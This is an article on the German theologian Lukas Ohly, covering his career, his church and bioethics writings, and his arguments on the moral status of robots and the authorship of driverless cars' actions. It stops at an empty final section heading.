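# Lukas Ohly: Protestant theologian, pastor and ethicist at Goethe University Frankfurt

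## Training, parish and university post

Lukas Ohly (born 1969 in Frankfurt am Main) is a German Protestant theologian who has been a pastor since 2000 and has taught at Goethe University Frankfurt since 2004. His subject is systematic theology, which sets out and tests the content of Christian belief (dogmatics) and its account of right action (ethics). He has done both jobs for over twenty years, which makes his academic standing easy to misjudge. He writes about assisted dying as a member of a profession that cares for the dying and conducts funerals, and about church policy as someone who has to work under it.

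### The path to the professor's title

Protestants in Germany belong to regional churches (Landeskirchen), self-governing bodies that are each responsible for a territory. A future pastor normally sits two examinations in one of them. The first closes the university degree and the second closes the Vikariat, a period of supervised practical training. According to the curriculum vitae that Ohly issued in 2025, he passed the first in 1996 and the second in 1999, both in the church of Hesse and Nassau, whose territory includes most of Frankfurt. (The degree is loosening up. In October 2026 the assembly of Protestant theology faculties cleared the way for a more flexible version that students can finish with a bachelor's, as *Bachelor in Theologie kann sinnvoll und hilfreich sein* (2026) reports.)

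In 1998, between the two examinations, he completed a master's degree in philosophy, also at Frankfurt. He received a scholarship from the Hessian Martin Luther Foundation in 1999 and took his doctorate in systematic theology in 2000 with a thesis on assisted dying. In the same year he became a pastor in the church of Kurhessen-Waldeck, which neighbours the church that had examined him and covers the Hanau area east of Frankfurt.

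Ohly began his university work by tutoring two foreign doctoral students in an English-language programme on religion in dialogue from 2002 to 2004. In 2004 he also received a teaching assignment (Lehrauftrag), a commission to give courses that is not a permanent post. In 2007 the church district of Hanau, a grouping of neighbouring parishes, made him its director of theological studies. That same year Frankfurt awarded him the Habilitation, the German qualification after the doctorate that entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently. It usually requires a second large thesis, and his dealt with human genetic engineering and cloning. *Ohly, Lukas 1969-*, an entry in the theological database IxTheo, classes his doctorate as medical ethics and his Habilitation as bioethics, so he came to the university as a specialist in the ethics of medicine and the life sciences.

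Ohly has been an außerplanmäßiger Professor (apl. Professor) since 2013. The title means roughly "professor outside the plan", where the plan is the university's list of established posts. Universities give it to habilitated teachers who do not hold a chair. Ohly is properly called Professor and may teach his subject in his own right, but he does not hold one of the department's established professorships. English-language readers who see "Prof. Dr." on a book cover will tend to assume that he does.

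Ohly's course list shows that he taught every semester from the winter of 2004/05 to the summer of 2025. In the three summers missing from his Frankfurt list, he taught elsewhere. In 2008 and 2009 he taught Christian doctrine from the standpoint of moral theory and the doctrine of God at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In 2010 he lectured at the University of Balamand in Lebanon on "Problems of Bioethics", a title he used again for an English-language book two years later. In the summer of 2020, on top of his Frankfurt teaching, he stood in at Cologne with four courses, all online because of the pandemic. His subjects range from the Ten Commandments and the two natures of Christ to business ethics, with courses on digital technology from 2013 on. He was nominated for his university's prize for excellent teaching, the 1822-Universitätspreis, in 2014, 2016 and 2022.

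Ohly has sat on the theological chamber of the church of Kurhessen-Waldeck since 2010. The church office in Kassel published a volume of the chamber's texts in 2015, and Ohly lists himself among its contributors. He has chaired the committee on church and society since 2016. His CVs from 2024 and 2025 list the same offices.

### Writing about his own church

Ohly publishes much of his writing about the church in the *Deutsches Pfarrerblatt*, a journal for pastors, and some of it is blunt. In *Antireformatorische Verirrungen* ("Anti-Reformation Aberrations"), Ohly (2014) objected to the aptitude tests that churches set for students preparing for the ministry. He argued on theological grounds that the tests go against the Reformation, and he called his objection overdue.

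The churches have their own interest in these graduates, whom they will employ. Under the rules of the EKD, the federation of the regional churches, each church puts graduates who apply for practical training through a selection procedure that includes an interview. The administrative court of the Evangelische Landeskirche in Württemberg held in its *Leitsatz und Urteil* (2006) that courts must respect a church's own power of judgement in hiring. Another document from the same church illustrates what such a judgement covers. An admissions committee doubted whether one applicant could tell the essential from the inessential, could learn to lead a parish, and had become clear about his calling.

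A Protestant theologian might understandably object to a committee grading a calling. The Württemberg applicant, however, had already finished his degree and was applying for a place in the church's own training. Ohly's protest concerned people who were still students, and the churches' claim to act as an employer is weaker in their case. Three years later, *Fragwürdige kirchliche Auswahlverfahren* (2017), in the same journal, questioned the selection procedures again, this time from the perspective of pastoral psychology.

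During the pandemic, Ohly wrote about the church's exclusion of unvaccinated people. In *Verpflichtung zur Inklusion* ("Obligation to Include", 2022), he argued from the ethics of recognition, which starts from what people owe one another as members of a shared community. He had co-edited a book on recognition the year before. In a companion article, also from 2022, he asked whether, in society at large, compulsory vaccination would be better than excluding those who refuse it.

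*Ethik der Kirche* (Ohly, 2022), published the same year, provided a framework for these occasional pieces. In its 342 pages, Ohly treated the ethics of the church as a subject in its own right, which he described in the subtitle as neglected. The book appeared in a series of which he is the managing editor. He then taught the material in a seminar on whether the church can still act ethically as its numbers fall, and in a lecture course named after the book. In 2024 he wrote about what a study of sexualised violence in the Protestant church implies for the ethics of institutions.

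Ohly wrote another 2022 book, a textbook on ethical terms in biblical perspective, which was meant to draw on practice and be useful in it. A reviewer for Bibelwerk acknowledged this attempt to connect academic study with parish work but doubted that it succeeded. For instance, Ohly discusses bodiliness using the passage in First Corinthians where Paul compares his readers to the temple of God, and the reviewer wondered whether it is fair to read such texts for such themes.

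### The dispute over a "church of the poor"

Ohly combines the roles of pastor and ethicist most clearly in a short exchange in *Armut und Reichtum, Mangel und Fülle*, the 2023 yearbook of his department at Goethe University Frankfurt. Pope Francis had said in 2013 that he wanted a poor church and a church for the poor. The editors asked Ohly and Christine Wenona Hoffmann, the department's professor of practical theology, whether this made sense for Protestants too.

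Ohly agrees that a church has good reason to pay special attention to poor people. Jesus told his followers to stand by people in need, and poverty makes most other kinds of need worse. Poor people have worse chances in education, live less healthily and receive less respect. But Ohly has trouble with the slogan "church of the poor", starting with the question of what such a church would be for.

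If the church's purpose were to abolish poverty, its task would end once it succeeded, and so would preaching, worship and prayer, which Ohly finds absurd. He also thinks poverty will never be abolished, because it is partly relative. A woman on welfare in Germany is rich compared with a widow in Afghanistan, but within her own society her chances of education, health and recognition are limited in a similar way. Only a completely equal society would be free of relative poverty, and it could not allow anyone a talent or ambition that brought an advantage. Even where wealth is fairly equal, he adds, large differences of status remain and do similar damage. He concludes that freeing people from disadvantages is a wider and better goal than ending poverty.

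The first part of this argument is hasty. The church's task would end with poverty only if fighting poverty were its only task, and a church that wants to abolish poverty can still have other reasons to hold services. The point about relative poverty is stronger.

The church needs resources to make up for disadvantages, so it has to be better off than the people it helps. Without wealth, it would need some other privilege, such as skilled members who work for nothing or access to other people's fortunes, and that access would take a considerable apparatus of power. Ohly thinks a church with its own assets can organise help more reliably and leaves third parties freer.

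His next argument sounds the most like a pastor's. Poverty is largely hidden because people are ashamed of it. Someone who discloses their income may get a food bank pass but feel worthless doing so. A church of the poor might not know who its poor are, and it could find out only by forcing them to reveal their poverty despite their shame. So he proposes that the church deal with the effects of poverty that are publicly visible. If a girl has not been signed up for the confirmation group's trip, for example, the pastor should remove whatever is stopping the girl from going, without needing to know whether her family is poor.

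Ohly wants the Protestant church to live off its capital, because income tied to membership shrinks as members leave. He writes that anyone who wants to stand up for the poor has to be economically strong. He cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes grow faster than small and medium ones, and he calls the church the largest owner of real estate in Germany. He says it should make its property more flexible and have investment professionals manage it instead of church officials trained in other fields.

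Hoffmann does not want a materially poor church either. She finds no biblical ground for glorifying the poor or for demanding equal structures. For her, the problem is that the Protestant churches do a great deal for poor people through the Diakonie, their welfare organisation, but largely apart from ordinary parish life. In the parish itself, habits, traditions and unspoken codes keep people out and often shame them, even where everyone means well. She responds with the "preferential option for the poor", a phrase from liberation theology, the movement that reads the Gospel from the side of the oppressed. She takes it to mean moving from acting for the poor to acting with them, and finally to the poor acting themselves. This would require the people who already belong to examine critically their own culture and the power it gives them.

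The two agree about the bank account but differ about who acts. For Ohly, the church removes obstacles and the poor benefit. He complains that the slogan devalues the role of poor people in the church, but his own proposal gives them no larger role. His approach to the confirmation trip spares the girl questions about her parents' income, which is a real gain, but it assumes that she is already in the confirmation class. Hoffmann worries about families who never felt they could come through the door. Ohly's appeal to Piketty is also awkward, because the mechanism that would keep the church solvent widens the gap between rich and poor. Ohly could answer that a church with no money helps nobody. This is probably true, but it doesn't settle how far a church should profit from the inequality whose effects it is trying to relieve.

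### Phenomenology and Widerfahrnis

In his church writings, Ohly argues mostly about institutions and what they owe people. These writings rest on a philosophical method that he has increasingly made his own. Around 2015 he listed bioethics first among his research fields, with the phenomenology of experiencing God further down. By 2025 he listed the methods of systematic theology first, followed by theology and phenomenology, with the philosophers Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Hermann Schmitz as his points of reference.

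Phenomenology describes how things appear in experience before explaining their causes. Suppose a door slams while someone is reading. A causal explanation would mention a draught, sound waves and the nerves of the ear. A phenomenologist would start with how the noise broke in and made the reader jump before thinking of a door. These descriptions are compatible, because explaining the noise doesn't change what it was like to be startled. The reader can decide whether to get up and look, but can't decide whether to be startled. In German, such an experience is called a Widerfahrnis, something that befalls a person who neither chose nor produced it. Grief is also like this, on a larger scale, and Ohly was writing about the phenomenology of mourning as early as 2004. The approach appeals to theologians because faith, too, can be described as something that happens to people rather than a theory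 they have put together. But describing the experience doesn't show who or what caused it, so anyone who wants to speak of God here needs a further argument.

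## The lived body, dying and creation in his ethics

Many of the experiences that befall people, such as hunger, tiredness and pain, come through the body. In his ethics, Ohly adopts a distinction that phenomenologists draw using the two German words for the body. The Körper is the body as a physical object, which a doctor can weigh, scan and operate on. The Leib, or lived body, is the body as a person experiences it from within.

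Hermann Schmitz, one of the philosophers Ohly relies on, defined the Leib as what people can feel of themselves in the region of their body without using sight, touch or the other senses. After a dental injection, for example, a patient's lip can feel twice its normal size though it looks the same in the mirror. The swelling belongs to her Leib, not to the Körper she sees in the mirror. She isn't mistaken, because she knows her lip hasn't grown.

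In 2009 Ohly published an article deriving God's omniscience from the phenomenology of the lived body. The concept has a clearer use in medical ethics. A doctor can fully describe a drug, a gene edit or an implant as a change to the Körper (the physical body), but that description leaves out how the patient lives with the result as a Leib (a lived body).

Ohly also sees a difficulty with the distinction between Leib and Körper. He asks whether a child playing a computer game is in front of the screen or in her virtual role. He thinks the child's own perception gives no clear answer, and that Leib and Körper start to merge. But the distinction arguably works rather well here, since one can say that the child's Körper is on the sofa while she feels herself to be somewhere else.

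### The end and the beginning of life

The German word Sterbehilfe ("help with dying") can cover killing patients at their request, helping them to kill themselves, stopping treatment, and giving pain relief that may shorten life. Ohly published his doctoral thesis on the subject as *Sterbehilfe* (2002), subtitled "Human Dignity between Heaven and Earth". Librarians filed it under care of the dying, human dignity, and the theological doctrine of the human being. The last heading suggests that Ohly approached the question of what doctors may do by asking what a human being is.

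Both sides of the debate over assisted dying appeal to dignity, so the appeal settles little by itself. Supporters hold that dignity includes choosing when to die, and opponents hold that a human life has dignity however ill the person is. Much therefore depends on what counts as a patient's own decision. In 2016, Ohly and a colleague argued that autonomy includes living through a decision as well as arriving at a result. An advance directive, in which people refuse certain treatments ahead of time, preserves only the result.

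Suppose a healthy woman of fifty signs a directive against artificial ventilation, and at sixty she is in a coma. Her doctors can read what she decided, but the paper doesn't contain the act of deciding, which made the refusal hers. Ohly doesn't conclude that doctors should ignore the directive, and he regards the legal changes that strengthened patients' autonomy as groundbreaking. He objects to education that treats filling in such forms as all there is to autonomy. This warning is sensible, but it doesn't help the doctors. If they set the directive aside, the woman still doesn't experience making the decision, because somebody else makes it for her.

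Ohly wrote about the presumed will of coma patients in 2006, and in 2021 he wrote an article on assisted suicide with Sigurd Rink, a former military bishop of the Protestant church. The question had become urgent in Germany because the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down the ban on organised assistance with suicide in 2020.

His second thesis, *Der gentechnische Mensch von morgen und die Skrupel von heute* (2008) ("The Genetically Engineered Human of Tomorrow and the Scruples of Today"), deals with two techniques used at the beginning of life, germline therapy and reproductive cloning. Germline therapy changes the genes of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that later generations can inherit the change. Reproductive cloning would produce a child with almost exactly the same genes as an existing person. Both were hypothetical for humans when Ohly wrote. In 2018 the Chinese researcher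 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

Ohly concentrated on objections in principle. Unlike objections from risk, these would still hold if the technique were safe and every edited child were healthy. His subtitle connects them with the constitution of the human lived body and the way a person becomes a self.

An argument from the lived body would run roughly like this. Parents have an embryo edited to remove a hereditary disease. In terms of the Körper, the laboratory has replaced a few letters of DNA. The daughter will never feel the change, and she will live her body from within like anybody else. So if the edit wrongs her even though it makes her healthier, the wrong must lie in how she can relate to her own body. Nobody chooses the body they start life with, but somebody else partly chose hers, and she may find it harder to regard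 it as simply her own.

The obvious objection is that without the edit she would still have had genes she didn't choose, plus the disease, so it is hard to see what freedom she has lost. A defender of the argument can reply that parents, unlike chance, have plans for their child, and she may feel that she has to live up to them. That reply has some force against parents who edit a child's genes because they want a musician, but very little against parents who want their daughter to survive childhood.

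Ohly was also interested in the scruples themselves. In 2005 he wrote about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers clone embryos to obtain cells for treatment, under the title "Das Erschrecken vor sich selbst" ("Being Frightened of Oneself"). Fright is a Widerfahrnis (something that befalls a person), but not a reliable guide to what is wrong. Many people recoiled from the first test-tube babies and later got used to them.

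A year later he drew on the American philosopher Saul Kripke in an article about embryos. Kripke argued that a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. If that is right, editing an embryo changes what someone will be like but doesn't replace them with someone else.

### Creation without a fixed order

Ohly's book *Schöpfungstheologie und Schöpfungsethik im biotechnologischen Zeitalter* ("Theology and Ethics of Creation in the Age of Biotechnology") gives little support to the common Christian objection to genetic engineering that people should leave living things as God made them. According to the publisher's description, Ohly (2015) rejects the opposition between creation and evolution because humans have themselves become creators of new life, such as synthetic organisms and artificial intelligence. He concludes that the older question of how reality can arise at all needs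 a new answer, and he proposes a theory of reality that combines scientific and theological knowledge in a phenomenological framework.

Ohly has a chapter on synthetic biology and the "befalling" of life, and in an earlier chapter he pairs befalling with factuality, the fact that something is so. He may mean that life can befall even the people who planned it. In 2010, for example, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States put a chemically built genome into a bacterial cell, and the cell multiplied. They knew the whole sequence they wanted, yet a single missing letter in one gene delayed them for weeks. However good their plan was, they had to wait to see whether anything would live.

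This argument has limited force in debates about creation and evolution, because a bacterium in a laboratory will not persuade someone who rejects evolution on the grounds that Genesis speaks of six days. It works better against the assumption that God and natural causes compete, so that whatever biologists can explain or build is taken away from God. For Ohly, the theological question concerns the fact that anything is there at all, and it remains open no matter who built it. He connects this with the Holy Spirit and treats presence as one of the Spirit's basic phenomena. In the same year he published a separate theology of the Spirit, *Anwesenheit und Anerkennung* ("Presence and Recognition").

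Beyond laboratories, the ethical side of the book also covers personal life. Ohly writes about falling in love as something that happens to people, asks whether life is an addiction, and has a chapter on what is wrong with adultery. In that chapter he says adultery breaks a "supposed" order of creation. Theologians have long used the term "order of creation" for arrangements, such as marriage, that they believe God built into the world. Anyone who doubts such an order can't simply use it to decide what people may do to their genes.

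Ohly answers the charge of "playing God" by arguing that the Bible describes humans as made in God's image, and that this includes creative action that changes creation. Some biblical scholars reply that the same passage also limits human rule over nature. Ohly grants that they may be right, but points out that the text doesn't specify where the limits are.

### Becoming someone else

Unlike an embryo, a competent adult who wants to alter her own brain can consent, and in this case Ohly comes closest to drawing a firm line. In *Können wir autonom unser Gehirn manipulieren, bis wir jemand anderes sind?* (2014), he asked whether we can autonomously manipulate our brain until we are someone else. He approached the question through a feature of subjectivity, at a time when neuroscience had raised doubts about whether human decisions are autonomous. The 2016 article builds on this work and sets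 out the reasoning in more detail.

He thinks the difference between healing and improving is blurred, so he doesn't base his argument on it. An implant that lets a blind person see could in theory give a sighted person the colour vision of a bee. A chip that restores speech after a stroke might help schoolchildren learn foreign languages. And if several cups of coffee are fine, it is hard to condemn a tablet with the same amount of caffeine.

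The usual objections to brain enhancement don't convince him either. He argues that it is unfair only as long as it is limited to the privileged, and that health insurance could pay for everyone, though he admits that people would then find it harder to refuse. Side effects don't justify a ban, since almost everything people do has side effects, and he sees no objective point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, short of a threat to humanity's existence. People may even risk their freedom, as they do with alcohol. He accepts that several objections together might justify regulation.

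That leaves the worry about becoming someone else. Ohly imagines a chip that enables a person to speak a language she has never learned. His argument goes like this:

1. A person decides autonomously only if she can experience the decision as really coming from her.
2. What she decides can't show her this. She has to go through the process of deciding.
3. Someone who has to train a skill goes through such a process, and can decide whether the effort is worth it.
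4. The chip supplies the skill and skips the process.

The woman may have chosen the chip freely, but it gives her an ability she has never made her own. She can choose not to speak French, but according to Ohly that is a different freedom from deciding not to learn it. By choosing the chip she has subordinated herself to a competence that is foreign to her, so her autonomy hasn't grown. For him, this is where changing oneself turns into becoming someone else. He would accept mental enhancements that don't skip the process of making an ability one's own, which seems to include coffee and any implant that people have to learn to use.

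One could object that the woman can have an off switch. Ohly recommends such switches so that users keep control over their implants, but he denies that one solves this problem, because the subject who presses it is not the subject who appears once the chip is off. Here he assumes what he needs to prove, that the chip has turned her into someone else. If it hasn't, the same woman presses the switch and carries on without French.

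It is doubtful that the chip creates a new subject. A woman who woke up speaking French, with her memories, friends and habits intact, would strike most people as the same woman with a new ability. Ohly has a good case that the skill isn't fully hers, but he needs a further argument to show that she has become a new subject. That argument would be easier to make about a device that rewrote her values or memories. Medicines for mood are also a difficulty for him if skipping the process of learning is supposed to make someone a stranger to herself. Some people who take antidepressants report feeling like themselves again, although the drug caused much of the change without any learning.

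Ohly also brings God into this argument. A person can't decide to be free, he reasons, because she would already have to be free to do so. Nor can she choose to have the experience of deciding, since she can only pay attention to a decision once she is caught up in it. Her freedom therefore depends on something that happens to her. Ohly connects this with Martin Luther, who called the will unfree and dependent on God's grace. On his account, people experience their dependence on God in freely shaping their own lives. The chip replaces this dependence with dependence on information technology, so the charge of playing God, which he had rejected as a general objection, applies in a narrower form.

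The first half of this argument is persuasive, since nobody can have chosen all the conditions of their own choosing. The step to God needs a further argument, as it does with any Widerfahrnis. Ohly carefully describes the experience as an occasion to speak of God. A reader without religious beliefs could accept his test for brain implants without speaking of God.

### What a theory of ethics can do

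His general theory makes the step from an account of experience to a verdict on implants look less secure. *Ethik als Grundlagenforschung* ("Ethics as Basic Research"; Ohly, 2020) starts from the many new systems of ethics that scholars have proposed. He thinks they have shown a gap between laying the foundations of ethics and applying them, which neither deduction from principles to cases nor induction from cases to principles can close. The debate over assisted dying illustrates the problem with deduction, since two people can share the principle of human dignity and still disagree about the same patient.

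Ohly responds by giving foundational work and applied ethics different aims. Foundational work is basic research, whose only goal is ethical knowledge, and it is loosely connected to applied ethics. It doesn't have to solve practical problems, just as a physicist who studies the structure of matter doesn't have to produce a better battery.

Ohly also holds that any foundation of ethics must include the immediacy of ethical experience. Someone who sees a toddler wobble at the top of the stairs reaches out before thinking of any principle. They experience the demand to act as a Widerfahrnis, something that befalls them. Because theology relates such categories to God, Ohly finds a theological element in every ethics, including secular ethics, though he wants his foundation to remain open to pluralism.

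Ohly's claim concerns the categories secular philosophers need and doesn't require them to believe in God, though they may feel he has enlisted them without their consent. They can agree that people feel moral demands before they start reasoning, and still explain this by evolution or upbringing. The loose connection between theory and practice is a bigger problem for Ohly. A pastor at a bedside needs to know what to do, and Ohly's own test for brain implants moves in a few steps from a theory of experience to a judgement about a device. If the gap is as wide as he says, that judgement needs other support, such as evidence about how people with implants experience what they can do.

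## From bioethics to the moral status of robots

In the summer of 2013 Ohly again taught a lecture course on problems of bioethics at Frankfurt, along with a new seminar on ethics in cyberspace. That winter he gave a lecture course on cyberspace, and in the summer of 2014 he taught a seminar on living with robots and being steered by them. By about 2015 he listed theological and ethical problems of robotics second among his research fields, after bioethics, and the ethics of virtual realities as current work.

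His CVs give no reasons for the move, but his publications make it look less abrupt than it sounds. *Virtuelle Bioethik* (2015), a volume he edited, combines both subjects in its title, and one of his chapters in it deals with the "virtual dimension" of the phrase "playing God". He edited *Ethik im Cyberspace* (2017) with Catharina Wellhöfer, his co-author on brain enhancement the year before, and the two also wrote an article that year on privately owned drones. In the summer of 2019 he lectured on the ethical problems of AI and robotics and gave a seminar called "Persons, Animals, Computers", on the moral status of intelligent beings.

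That seminar applied an old question of bioethics to robots. Debates about embryos or coma patients are often about what kind of being they are and what others owe them. Ohly had worked on such questions since his thesis on assisted dying, and he never dropped bioethics. His 2025 CV lists it and medical ethics next to the ethics of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. This interpretation rests on titles and dates, and he may have had quite different reasons for the seminar, such as student demand.

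Peter Lang published Ohly's 165-page *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019) ("Ethics of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence") on 29 April, around the start of the lecture course, in the series Ohly manages. According to the description on the book site READO, the debate about digitalisation alternates between hopes of salvation and fears of catastrophe, and theological ethics is still finding its approach to the subject. The claim about theological ethics is a little unfair, since in 2017 alone the *Zeitschrift für evangelische Ethik*, a German journal of Protestant ethics, printed *Wenn Autos Menschen fahren* (2017) ("When Cars Drive People"), Gräb-Schmidt's *Autonome Systeme* (2017), on autonomous systems and human freedom, and Ohly's article on drones.

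### Two criteria

A being has moral status if others owe it moral consideration for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, while smashing the neighbour's laptop wrongs only the neighbour. The philosopher Janina Loh (2018) separates the question of whether robots might be "moral patients", which have moral rights or moral worth, from the question of whether they might even be "moral agents", which have duties. There are fewer moral agents than moral patients, since children and some people with impairments don't usually count as agents.

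The common answer is that robots are neither. *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht* ("Social Robots from an Ethical Point of View") ties moral rights to sentience, the capacity to suffer, or consciousness. Robots have none of these, on this view, so as far as the robots themselves are concerned people may treat them as they like. The Association of German Scientists, or VDW (2019), reasons that no AI has a goal of its own, so it is never an end in itself and therefore not a subject. (Ohly might not put it that way. In 2014 he had published a critique of "for its own sake" as a category for justifying ethical claims.)

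Unlike these answers, which are based on something missing inside the machine, Ohly's argument starts from what happens when a person meets a robot. According to READO's description of the book, he holds that such meetings lack essential features of an encounter between subjects. People can't feel lasting shame before a robot, and they can't ascribe its ability to learn to any being that learns. He calls these theological criteria of human status and says that nobody can replicate them.

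That is a bold conclusion from two short observations. Spelled out, the argument from shame needs something like this:

1. A person who is lastingly ashamed before someone experiences that someone as a subject who sees her and whose view of her counts.
2. Nobody can be lastingly ashamed before a robot.
3. So nobody encounters a robot as a subject of this kind.
4. A being has the status of a human only if others can encounter it as such a subject.
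5. So robots don't have the status of humans.

The first premise has a well-known precursor in Jean-Paul Sartre, about whom Ohly wrote in 2005 and 2006. Sartre imagined a man peeping through a keyhole, absorbed in what he sees. When the man hears footsteps in the corridor, he suddenly sees himself as the person behind him must see him. In feeling ashamed, he is already aware that somebody is there, without first working out that the other person has a mind.

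The argument from learning also rests on the premises that learning in the full sense requires someone who gains an ability they lacked, and that only beings that learn in this sense have the status of humans. A robot's performance improves, but nobody is there who learns, so on this argument robots don't have that status.

A warehouse robot might learn to grip wet bottles using software that measures how far each attempt missed and adjusts a large set of numbers so that the next attempt misses by less. If the company then copies those numbers to five thousand other robots overnight, it is hard to say which robot has learned to grip bottles. The first one may already have been scrapped. When a child learns to ride a bicycle, the skill stays with the child who practised and fell off, because she can't copy it to anyone else.

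The example makes Ohly's premise attractive, but it proves less than he needs. If doctors could copy a woman's memories into five thousand other people, everyone would be confused about who had learned French, but nobody would conclude that the first woman hadn't. Ohly rules out a learner in the robot by assuming that there is nobody in it, and anyone who doubts his conclusion will also doubt that assumption.

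Animals also pose a problem for Ohly's criteria. A dog learns, and the learning is clearly its own. It is less clear whether people can be ashamed before a dog, although the philosopher Jacques Derrida wrote about his embarrassment at standing naked in front of his cat. If the shame test excludes dogs, a being can fail it and still have some moral status. Ohly's criteria concern the status of humans, so a robot that failed both could still be owed what people owe a dog. To rule that out, he would need another criterion, most obviously the capacity to suffer.

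### Why nobody could build them

An engineer can give a robot a camera, a face that looks disappointed, and a voice that comments on what the camera has just recorded, but shame, if it occurs at all, happens to the person standing in front of the robot. It is a Widerfahrnis, an experience that befalls someone, and because Ohly relates such experiences to God, he can call a criterion of this kind theological. Readers who don't accept that connection can still agree that an engineer cannot build shame into the robot.

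Van Oorschot (2023), in *Theologische Positionen zu Transhumanismus und KI*, a survey of the German-language debate, places Ohly among the theologians who point to this side of human life. She finds that they do so to maintain a categorical distinction between humans and machines, whereas philosophers of technology tend to look for differences of degree. She also counters inflated expectations of AI by citing his statement that humans will not become creators of new subjects.

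Four years earlier Ohly had counted AI among the new forms of life that humans create. The two statements are consistent if making something alive or intelligent isn't yet making a subject. But his own theology of creation makes this position harder to defend, because in it life seems able to befall even the people who planned it, and perhaps a subject could too. Parents don't construct their child as a subject either. So even if no engineer can construct a subject from a plan, one might still arise in something engineers have constructed. Ohly can answer that this hasn't happened, but his evidence would be that nobody is lastingly ashamed before a robot, so his answer depends heavily on whether that is true.

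### Embarrassed by a machine

People can get embarrassed in front of machines. A patient may well blush when she has to describe a rash aloud to a talking robot, though she would type the same words into a search engine without embarrassment.

Ohly's premise still holds because of the word "lasting". If a robot vacuum cleaner rolls into the bathroom while a woman is undressing, she may reach for a towel, but her shame passes when she remembers what it is. If the shame lasts, she is probably thinking about who might see the pictures, which is a reasonable worry if the device has a camera and an internet connection. She would then feel shame before people. Similarly, a sunbather who sees a private drone above the garden minds the person holding the remote control.

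But how long shame lasts depends on what people believe. The EZW, a Protestant institute that studies religious movements and worldviews, describes machine consciousness as something people ascribe to machines from outside, and thinks that more and more people expect machines to develop it. A man who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year might start drinking again, lie to it about this, and then be unable to bring himself to open the app. He may stay ashamed for as long as he believes that someone is there.

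Ohly could say the man is mistaken, and Ohly may well be right, but something other than shame would have to show it. Ohly could also say that the shame will fade once the man understands what a chatbot is. Most likely, the man would come to understand that the chatbot has no experiences, which is the common criterion that the argument from shame had seemed not to need. Sartre's keyhole example raises the same problem, because the man at the keyhole may go on feeling caught even if the footsteps were a false alarm and the corridor is empty.

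People can also fail to feel shame when they should. A slaveholder could undress in front of a servant without embarrassment, but that was a failing in the slaveholder and didn't make the servant any less a person. So the absence of shame before a being can't by itself show that nobody is there, and with robots someone might suspect that people haven't looked properly. I don't think this makes today's warehouse robots any more likely to be subjects, but it does mean that premise 2 needs independent support.

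The criterion is whether others can be ashamed before a being, so humans who feel no shame themselves can still meet it. A father who has screamed at his newborn can be ashamed before the child for years, though the child understood nothing. This is an advantage over theories that make moral status depend on what someone can do, because the criterion covers babies and people with severe dementia without making exceptions for them. A person who is never ashamed before anybody doesn't refute it, as long as the test is whether anyone at all could be ashamed before a being.

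The learning criterion works less well here. The comatose woman with the advance directive isn't learning and may never learn again. Ohly can't mean that she has lost her human status. He could say that she is still the kind of being that learns, even if she can't at present, or that learning is a sign of human status which some humans don't show. Either answer seems possible, but the second would stop him from inferring anything about a robot's status from the absence of learning.

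Some thinkers give up the search for such signs. Lenhart's (2020) review of Loh's book *Roboterethik* describes two such approaches: Donna Haraway's ethics of kinship, which can include robots as kin, and Lucy Suchman's view that humans and non-humans shape one another as they interact. On views like these, a care robot's status might depend on how the residents of the home live with it.

Ohly is closer to this view than his verdict suggests, since he too begins with the relationship rather than the robot's inner workings. But people can choose to treat a robot as kin, whereas they can't choose to feel shame before it. This gives Ohly a decent but incomplete reply to the charge that his criterion is only a matter of custom, because custom strongly influences when people feel shame. Children who grow up with talking machines may be ashamed of different things than Ohly, who was born in 1969.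 If they felt lasting shame before the machines, Ohly would have to grant the machines moral status or explain why this shame doesn't count.

Van Oorschot criticizes the theological debate more generally as a "mirror imaginary", in which theologians' picture of the technology owes more to their picture of the human being than to the systems that exist. Ohly's shame test is open to this criticism because it would treat a 1970s welding arm and a talking humanoid alike, regardless of how either works. This can be seen as a strength, since his view doesn't go out of date with every new model, but it also makes it hard to say what technical evidence could change his mind.

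### Who is the author of a swerve?

In the article *Was heißt hier autonom?* ("What does 'autonomous' mean here?"; Ohly, 2019), Ohly discussed the moral authorship of driverless cars. The moral author of an act, such as swerving to avoid a child and hitting a cyclist, is the one whose act it is and who has to answer for it.

The word "autonomous" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Engineers call a car autonomous if it can drive in traffic without a human driver, while philosophers since Immanuel Kant have used the word for a being that gives itself the law it acts on. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, therefore wants to settle whether the concept fits machines before anyone discusses holding cars responsible. Tretter (2026) reports in *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten* that the theologian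 Nicole Kunkel argues that AI is not autonomous because it lacks moral self-legislation, reflection on values and the ability to take responsibility, all of which autonomy requires. She prefers the term "autoregulative". She is writing about weapons, but her argument also applies to cars.

Ohly's work on brain implants leads to the same conclusion. There he held that a decision is autonomous only if the person making it can experience it as really coming from her. If the car experiences nothing, then on this test the swerve isn't its decision, however skilfully it steered. And if robots aren't subjects, as the 2019 book argues, the car can't be the author of the swerve.

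None of the humans fits the role of responsible party very well either. The passenger was reading. The programmers wrote software that learned from recorded traffic, and they never chose between this child and this cyclist. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Roboterethik* (2019) describes a "responsibility gap" in which neither programmers nor users can bear the full responsibility. It concludes that machines should not decide over life and death and that humans must always keep control. This is hard to achieve in a car, because a passenger who has half a second to look up from a book has no real control.

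A human driver who swerves in half a second hardly decides anything either. People still treat her as the author of the swerve because it was part of a drive she chose to make, at a speed she chose, and because she can face the cyclist's family afterwards and be ashamed. For the driverless car, more people made the corresponding choices, and they made them earlier. Someone judged the software good enough for that street, and someone settled how close it may pass to a cyclist in order to spare a pedestrian. In 2017 a commission set up by the German transport ministry laid down that cars must not sort potential victims by age or sex, which is also a human decision about swerves. Denying that the car is an author doesn't settle how to divide the blame among these people, but it does stop them from shifting it to the car.

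## Language models, action and the validity of texts

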